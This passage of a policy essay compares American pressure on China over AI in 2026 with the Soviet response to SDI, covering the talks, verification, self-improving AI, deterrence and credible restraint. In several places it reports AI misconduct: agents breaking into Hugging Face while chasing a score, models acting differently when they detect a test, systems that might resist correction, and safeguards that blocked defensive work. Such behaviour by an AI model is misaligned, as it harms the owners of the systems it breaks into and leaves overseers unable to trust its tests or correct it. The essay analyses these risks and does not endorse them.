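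Chinese state media and commentators reverse Bessent's account. They say Washington asked for the September talks because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side claims that the other came out of weakness, a claim that appeals to its audience at home. Soviet leaders behaved the same way after Reykjavik, when Yegor Ligachev assured the Politburo that American pressure had nothing to do with Soviet offers.

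Shared alarm is a better explanation for some of what happened. The Hugging Face break-in cannot have started the talks, because the two governments had agreed to them two months earlier, but it may well have shaped them. Officials would want an incident channel after a test escaped into someone else's computers, and Bessent proposed one two months after the break-in. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

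It is much less clear whether Beijing was alarmed. The agents were American, and so was the company that lost control of them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models but were blocked by the models' safeguards, so they used an open model from China. A Chinese official could see that story as a warning about AI or as a selling point for Chinese models.

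Trade bargaining best explains the setting of the September dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced the dialogue and said it took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The trade truce of autumn 2025 was due to expire in November 2026, and Heidi Crebo-Rediker, in Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of the Trump-Xi Summit*, said that its renewal loomed over the Beijing meeting although nobody raised it publicly. China's hold on rare earths also gave Washington a reason to keep the relationship calm, and AI may have been an easy item to add to a friendly package. But Bessent already ran the trade talks with China, so the venue may reflect only who took part.

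Beijing had also been asking for something like these talks for years. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included the phrase about keeping AI under human control that he later used in Washington. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed systems for risk warning and emergency response, an idea close to an incident channel. That July, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The organization started work in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

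These proposals concern cooperation, shared technology and common rules. They include no caps on Chinese models or access for foreign inspectors, so China gave up little in 2026 by agreeing to discuss its own themes. China may also make such offers because it is behind, in which case the American lead had an influence from the start. Beijing has become more active on AI governance as the gap has narrowed since 2023, which is some evidence against this explanation. But AI also became far more important in those years, which would have raised Beijing's interest whoever was ahead.

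The explanations are compatible and probably account for different things. China had made earlier offers, so it is unsurprising that Beijing agreed. The bigger change was in Washington, since Vice President J. D. Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he was not there to talk about AI safety. Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in are the most likely causes of that change, and trade talks supplied the dates and the negotiators. The American lead therefore seems to have played a smaller part than Bessent says.

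Future events could separate the explanations better:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | China offers more after big American advances and less as the gap closes | China's offers stay the same whoever is ahead |
| Shared alarm | Either government uses the channel to report a real incident | The channel stays silent after the next serious one |
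| Trade bargaining | The AI talks stop if the trade truce lapses in January 2027 | The AI talks continue through a trade fight |
| China's standing offers | China agrees only to what it has already proposed | China accepts inspections or caps that it never proposed |

The events of 2026 are only weak evidence that the American lead is pushing China to accept more than it otherwise would, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose you start out thinking it 50% likely that the lead is having this effect. If it is, the chance that China joins talks might be 90%. If it isn't, the chance is still perhaps 75%, given Geneva and China's own proposals. Learning that China joined talks therefore raises your estimate only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%.

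If China accepted a binding limit, that would be much stronger evidence that the lead is working than its joining the talks. Assume the chance of China accepting one by now is 30% if the lead is working and 3% if it isn't. If China had both joined the talks and accepted a limit, the estimated probability that the lead is working would rise to about 92%. Because China has not accepted one, the estimate is about 46%, slightly below where it started. Someone who thinks limits would take years to negotiate should expect few by now in either case, and should lower the estimate less.

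### Who gains in Beijing?

SDI helped Soviet design bureaus win money for old projects, and American chip controls have created similar winners in China, most clearly the chip makers. Customers who cannot count on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which has more orders than it can fill. Asia Times reports a Chinese consensus that further curbs will only push firms towards self-sufficiency, and domestic chip suppliers stand to make a great deal of money from that belief.

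The same controls hurt Chinese AI laboratories, which need more computing power than domestic factories can provide. Beijing seems to be serving both interests. Xi asked Trump for looser controls in 2026 while his government restricted imports of the H200s that Washington had already approved. He may want better chips than the H200, or the machines to make them. He may also want to be allowed to buy American chips without depending on them, or different ministries may be pursuing different policies.

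American controls also help Chinese diplomats present China to developing countries as the power that shares AI. Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A looser American policy would take away some of China's appeal to these countries.

The evidence on the security agencies is indirect. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty targets in industry and government. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Agencies that can use AI in this way have an obvious reason to dislike rules on it, and a Chinese agency would be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. But the episode doesn't show what those agencies advised Xi before the summits, or whether they influenced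 him.

The army's role is just as unclear. In September the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but Bessent is the only source for the Shenzhen principle on military decisions. Chinese officers may have objected to putting it in writing, or Bessent may have made a vague exchange sound firmer than it was. Beijing published the narrower nuclear pledge of 2024, so it does not refuse such wording on principle.

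Some influential Chinese scientists do favour limits. In 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who has chaired an expert committee advising the government on AI governance, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a *Science* paper urging governments to prepare for extreme risks from AI. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary from its AI governance centre, called the prospects for cooperation with the United States promising. If the talks were giving such people more influence, as happened with Velikhov's colleagues in Moscow, scientists would be in the AI Dialogue, arguing with the ministries. The September session was held inside trade talks, which did not look like a step towards that.

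Podvig could judge SDI's effect on Soviet hardliners from dated decisions and Kataev's notes. The Chinese leadership has released nothing comparable about its talks with Washington. Outsiders do not know what Xi's advisers told him about the size of the American lead, who proposed accepting the incident channel, or whether anyone opposed it. Much like the CIA in 1987, they have to infer the internal debate from purchases, appointments and speeches. Purchases show that the controls helped China's chip industry, but any claim that the controls have strengthened or weakened hardliners in the leadership is a guess.

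### Would China keep a deal?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) accept that the American lead makes China want an agreement, but they think this is a reason to refuse one. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, their July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China wants to slow everyone else down while it speeds up, and that it "intends to cheat". They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, but the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

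They also think inspectors could not catch the cheating. Inspectors can recognise a missile, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms treaties as precedents. They would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools, software and talent as broadly as possible than ask for its cooperation.

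The worry about unequal enforcement is reasonable. Whistleblowers, reporters and lawsuits would threaten a secret American project far more than a secret Chinese one. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar in breach of the ABM Treaty, and Russia deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Kaplan's disclosure makes cheating on AI look even easier, because it suggests that a single site like Huawei's Horinger might be able to train a frontier model.

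Their case is weaker on Chinese intentions. They cite no Chinese document or official to show that China plans to cheat, and infer it from China's conduct under trade agreements and from what other governments did. The Soviet record also includes the INF Treaty, which worked because American inspectors could count the missiles and watch Moscow destroy them.

Their two proposals also conflict. They say that computing power cannot be inspected, yet they want Washington to control who has it. To enforce export controls, officials have to know roughly where the chips are, which would also help them verify a limit on large training runs. Smuggling shows how incomplete that knowledge is, but it weakens both export controls and any treaty, so it is not a reason to prefer export controls.

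Others object that assuming China will cheat makes agreement harder. Xi made a version of this point in Washington when he told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) (roughly, "White House: US and Chinese presidents agree to call the technology 'super intelligence', not 'artificial intelligence'"). The *Straits Times* letter about Amodei's language also raised this objection. Hostile words alone probably matter less than these critics think. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" two weeks before he announced SDI, and he signed the INF Treaty less than five years later.

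A hostile policy matters more than the size of the American lead. Dodge and Hochberg would deny China technology whatever it did, so, as with Amodei's chip controls, accepting limits would not lift the pressure. China would therefore reject limits however large the lead, and Americans could cite the refusal as proof that China never meant to accept any.

Semafor found in May that even American supporters of an AI channel were wary of China, and that the debate did not follow party lines. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Dodge and Hochberg, by contrast, expect that under a formal treaty the side that cheats would learn more than the side that complies.

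How much Chinese cheating would harm the United States depends on the agreement. If Beijing failed to report an accident through the incident channel, Washington would be about as badly informed as it was before the channel existed. A broken pledge to keep people in charge of military decisions would be almost impossible to detect, but American commanders have their own reasons to keep people in charge. A secret breach of a cap on training would be far more dangerous, because American companies would be obeying the cap while a Chinese one moved ahead. The two governments have so far agreed only to measures whose failure would do little harm.

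## How far does the Soviet case carry over to AI?

The Soviet Union found cheap ways to defeat SDI and signed its arms treaties without getting the limits on SDI it had demanded. Some differences between China's situation and the Soviet one strengthen American pressure, while others weaken it.

### A working product and a richer rival

SDI never got beyond research, while AI models already write software, find security flaws and bring in revenue. Soviet scientists could tell their leaders that working beam weapons were a long way off, but Chinese advisers cannot offer the same reassurance about AI. China can therefore be more certain than the Soviet Union was that accepting an American lead would harm it, which strengthens the argument that outspending a rival can force restraint.

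Because AI is useful, limits on it are harder to accept. Soviet leaders could have given up orbiting lasers without losing anything that people used. Chinese leaders who capped their best models might lose exports, medicines and economic growth as well as weapons. An American president would also find AI harder to trade away than Reagan would have found SDI, which was a research programme. The biggest difference between the build-ups that won concessions and those that didn't was the builder's willingness to trade.

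China can also afford a longer contest. Even by the CIA's estimates, the Soviet economy was only a little over half the size of the American one, and its growth was slowing. China's economy is close to two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, and larger than America's after adjusting for prices. China also spends a far smaller share of its output on its armed forces than the Soviet Union did. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that Moscow retreated because its economy could no longer support the competition, China lacks the main Soviet motive for making concessions. But Chinese AI companies depend on foreign chips, which gives Washington leverage that Reagan lacked, since Moscow needed nothing from the United States to build countermeasures such as decoys. Washington will have this leverage at least until China can make enough good chips itself.

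### Private owners and uncounted weapons

Reagan could have stopped SDI with an order to one Pentagon office, but no president can promise what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic will do in five years unless Congress passes a new law. China therefore has to discount any American offer of restraint.

Private ownership does not seem to have made the American lead in AI look less like a military threat to China. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore feel as threatened as it would by a state programme, but have no single owner to bargain with.

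The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same models and each conclude that it was ahead. That weakens the third link in the argument for a commanding lead, which requires the rival to see that it has lost. It also weakens Kydd's case for outspending a rival, in which arms races reduce the risk of war by revealing who is stronger.

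Chips are easier to count than software. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, builds on this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND essay collection. Few factories make advanced chips, and each chip can do only so many operations a second. Inspectors could therefore ask a country to show how it had used its chips, and try to shrink the computing capacity left unaccounted for, which he calls "dark compute". He concedes that outside signals alone will probably not reveal whether a data centre does civilian or military work.

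The share of chips left unaccounted for would have to be very small. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 95% of them. At the speeds assumed earlier for Huawei's Horinger site, the other 50,000 could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Inspectors would have to account for 99% of the chips to make the run take a year.

Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons often cite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Besides private ownership and the difficulty of verification, the researchers stress that AI develops quickly and that no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree on the danger. Most of these differences make an agreement harder to reach, whoever is ahead.

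### When AI does the research

Chinese laboratories have so far trailed American ones by months while using far less compute. That lag would matter much more if AI took over AI research, because the leader could then use its better models to build still better ones. Anthropic's case for a durable lead rests largely on this feedback loop. SDI had no such loop, because a better interceptor could not design the next one.

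The loop works like this. Researchers find improvements that let the same chips produce a better model. If models do the research, a better model amounts to more researchers, or faster ones, who find the next improvement sooner. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Let *k* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. With a fixed stock of chips and fully automated research, each doubling of efficiency takes

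2^((1 − *k*)/*k*)

times as long as the one before. If *k* is above 1, progress speeds up, and if it is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the first doubling takes 4.6 months, the pace at which efficiency grows sixfold in a year.

| *k* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.6 months | 15 months | 67 months |
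| 1 | 4.6 months | 4.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 1.5 | 4.6 months | 1.8 months | 0.6 months |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents evidence suggesting that diminishing returns would not stop the acceleration from automating AI R&D, although the data are limited and the models simple. If the estimates held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

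The same lag would matter much more if software progress sped up. At today's sixfold yearly gain, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as that of a follower three months behind. If progress were ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as 30 months does today, and the leader's software would be about 88 times as efficient. The follower could still reproduce the leader's old models cheaply, but they would be worth much less.

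### Doubts about the loop

AI research needs chips to run experiments, so an AI that does research and thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for training runs to finish. If such waiting takes up a fifth of all research time and nobody can shorten it, research can never go more than five times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on studies suggesting that better algorithms may need bigger training runs and that extra researchers may need extra compute. Other work suggests that such bottlenecks need not prevent research from speeding up if automation spreads fast enough.

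A shortage of compute would slow the loop for everyone, but it would probably help the United States relative to China, because the side with more chips could run more experiments. The American lead would grow more slowly, but China would find it harder to close the gap with good ideas alone.

Some gains may also be impossible to repeat. One researcher argues that most progress in algorithms has come from better data. Filtering the text that models learn from looks like a one-time gain, although AI might keep producing better data for the later stages of training. AI agents could also get very good at raising benchmark scores without finding the breakthroughs that let a model learn efficiently in a new setting. The agents would then speed up narrow improvements and leave the most important ones to people.

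Forecasters have been cautious. In a survey cited by *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimated that the gains from automation were below the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

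A lead that grows by itself also depends on keeping the technology from leaking to rivals. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviewed, found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate, leaving rival teams close behind. If China stole a leading model's parameters, it could skip much of the research, but it might still have too few chips to keep up.

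If the loop works and security holds, the second link in the argument for a commanding lead becomes much stronger. The Soviet precedent would then be a poor guide to whether China could catch up, but it might still help predict what China would do if it found that it couldn't.

### What a rival does when it expects to lose everything

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive advantage. The leader's capabilities have to leap ahead, since rivals can keep pace with gradual gains, and the leader has to be able to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. SDI met neither condition, although some Soviet officials feared it might eventually meet the second.

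The United States came closer to such an advantage in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. Moscow refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. Researchers at RAND whom Hatz cites conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. This counts against Aschenbrenner's use of non-proliferation as a model for a deal offered from a commanding lead. The comparison is imperfect because the early American arsenal was small and Moscow had good reason to think it would soon catch up.

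Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in March 2025 that if a state races for superintelligence alone, its rivals will most likely sabotage the project, and that knowing this should discourage it from trying. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They hold that it already roughly exists and that governments should make it more stable.

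Sabotage would let the follower impose limits on the leader, the reverse of what the argument for a commanding lead predicts. Sabotaging data centres would resemble the Soviet plan to shoot down SDI's satellites. Like the satellites, data centres are expensive and exposed, and they depend on power lines and cables that run for miles.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone reaches artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. These estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three claims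 hold.

The attacks he considers escalate from hacking training runs and cutting cables, to assassinating researchers and firing missiles at data centres, to exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics. He thinks the milder ones are far more likely.

Critics say the threat lacks a clear trigger. An AI project, unlike a nuclear launch, has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable, and American companies could enlarge their training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague lines can deter too. Russian pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down over a NATO country, but they take fewer risks than they would if they expected no response. A step-by-step campaign would also show where China's limits lay before anyone used missiles.

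Fear of retaliation is a better reason to doubt the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They add that the United States ran a serious risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that visible signs of runaway AI progress might produce a similar crisis. China might also decide that it could follow closely enough that it wouldn't need to attack. The case for sabotage is therefore weak while the lead is a few months and gets stronger as the lead begins to compound.

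Delaney also notes that a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI if the United States slowed down too. This somewhat supports the idea that a very large lead could bring China to accept limits. But the agreement would come out of a crisis in which each side had reason to fear the other's next step, and it would bind the United States as well.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

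All of this assumes that superintelligence could make nuclear weapons useless. The Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts this in another chapter of the RAND collection. He argues that a nuclear state's security rests on being able to destroy some of an attacker's cities, and that there are many cheap ways to preserve that ability.

He argues that if AI could hack the systems that control a country's weapons, the country could cut those systems off from outside networks. If AI could build the perfect missile shield that Reagan wanted, the country could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, as smugglers do with drugs, instead of relying on missiles. If AI could track submarines and mobile launchers, the country could multiply its decoys. He responds to the suggestion that AI could also find every smuggled device by saying, "That would really be something."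 He has no countermeasure against an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems.

A disarming strike would also have to succeed the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. If it had 1,000 steps, each 99.9% reliable, and any failure let a warhead through, it would work about 37% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.99% would still leave almost a one in ten chance of losing a city.

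North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has not made it give up its bombs. Fearon compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. If the Chinese government thought its survival was at stake, it would care more about the outcome than Washington would. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, that alone would not let the United States dictate terms to China.

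If Fearon is right that defeating a missile shield built with superintelligent AI would still be cheaper than building it, the technical lesson of SDI carries over almost entirely to AI. He cites Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly in response to American missile defences, as the kind of weapon a worried state turns to.

Soviet designers had a decade or more to prepare for SDI, while China might have a few years or less to prepare for powerful AI. Rebuilding a nuclear force takes many years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. If AI sped up weapons research enough, a rival might find a way to defeat such a submarine before it went to sea. Decoys and hidden warheads take less time, but planting warheads in another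 country would be extraordinarily dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. Soviet leaders' exaggerated alarm about space-strike weapons supports the second point.

If Fearon is right, both conflict and concessions are less likely, because a China that trusts its nuclear weapons has less reason either to attack American data centres or to accept American limits.

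### Racing can cost the leader control

SDI might have failed, but it could not have escaped American control. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the new danger in an AI race, in addition to the familiar dangers of losing the race and starting a war. In reinforcement learning, capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a better score. Advanced models can often detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. If a system far more capable than its makers pursued the wrong goal, it might resist correction and be able to prevent it.

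A race makes developers more likely to lose control of AI because it leaves less time for safety work, encourages secrecy and rewards whoever loosens the restraints first. The problem gets worse as the prize becomes more decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control.

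A threat to keep racing is less believable when racing also endangers the country making the threat. Suppose American officials value winning at 10 points, stopping at 0 and losing control of AI at −100. If the chance of losing control is *p*, racing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes one in eleven. A Chinese government that knew American officials put the risk higher than that could refuse a deal and expect them to slow down anyway. The threat is most believable from leaders who think the risk is small, so a government that wants leverage has a reason to play down the risk.

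The shared danger may still not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a government gains from a first strike only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) ÷ *π*

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage if it fails, and *I* the cost of attempting it. If *π* is one half and *I* is 1, the prize has to be worth 102 when *D* is 100, and 1,002 when *D* is 1,000. Greater destruction makes waiting more attractive, because a government that waits is safe. In the AI race, a follower that waits suffers the full disaster if the leader loses control, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to hold back.

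That result depends on the leader racing just as hard whatever the follower does. If the follower's restraint let the leader slow down, waiting would reduce the danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The two governments' ability to influence each other's pace therefore matters more than how frightened each one is.

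A large lead does have one advantage, which is safety. In one model of technology races that Hatz reviews, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argue that a leader with time to spare can be careful. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead that way.

Rivals can also help each other avoid accidents without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a bomb. American laboratories have a similar reason to publish methods for keeping AI under control, though some of those methods might also help a rival build better models.

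### How could the leader promise restraint?

Gorbachev did not believe Reagan's offer to share SDI, and a government with a decisive advantage in AI would find it even harder to be believed. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do to convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI made that easy. They see two obstacles. Even if the United States would suffer for breaking a promise today, it may not once it is overwhelmingly strong. The leaders who have to keep the promise may also not be the ones who made it, or power may have changed them.

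They then go through the ways in which states usually make promises believable.

| Signal | Example | Would it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| A cost the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | Weakly, since a dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| A cost it pays now, whatever it does later | Spending heavily on safeguards | Hardly, since a state planning to attack would pay it too |
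| A cost it keeps paying, whatever it does | Maintaining the safeguards for years | Hardly, for the same reason |
| A cost it gets back if it keeps its word | Valuable assets in a third party's hands | Better, if the assets are worth enough |

For the last signal, they suggest that the United States could put a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, though they admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to this today. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They would remain useful in the meantime, so the United States could leave them there indefinitely. But it might become rich enough not to miss the chips, or strong enough to take them back by force.

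A stronger approach would make the attack impossible instead of expensive. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. Nobody yet knows how to make such refusals reliable. China would also have to verify that the models it knew about were safe and that there were no secret ones. Each model would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same rule, and a badly written rule that nobody could later change would be dangerous.

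The INF Treaty's inspectors only had to check on missiles, but inspectors for an AI treaty would have to prove that something does not exist, and keep proving it as models improve.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain, as China would be. Suppose Chinese leaders think it 60% likely that a decisive advantage is possible, 60% likely that the United States would gain it if so, and 80% likely that the United States would then use it against them. They would put the danger at about 29%. If they would consider a preventive attack at 25%, American measures that lowered the 80% estimate to 50% would be enough, because the danger would fall to 18%. Several imperfect measures together might do that.

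Some of the milder measures need no new technology. Congress could tighten its oversight of covert action and require the president to consult it before using force. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. Even these measures are risky, because a new rule about AI weapons might convince Beijing that the United States already has them.
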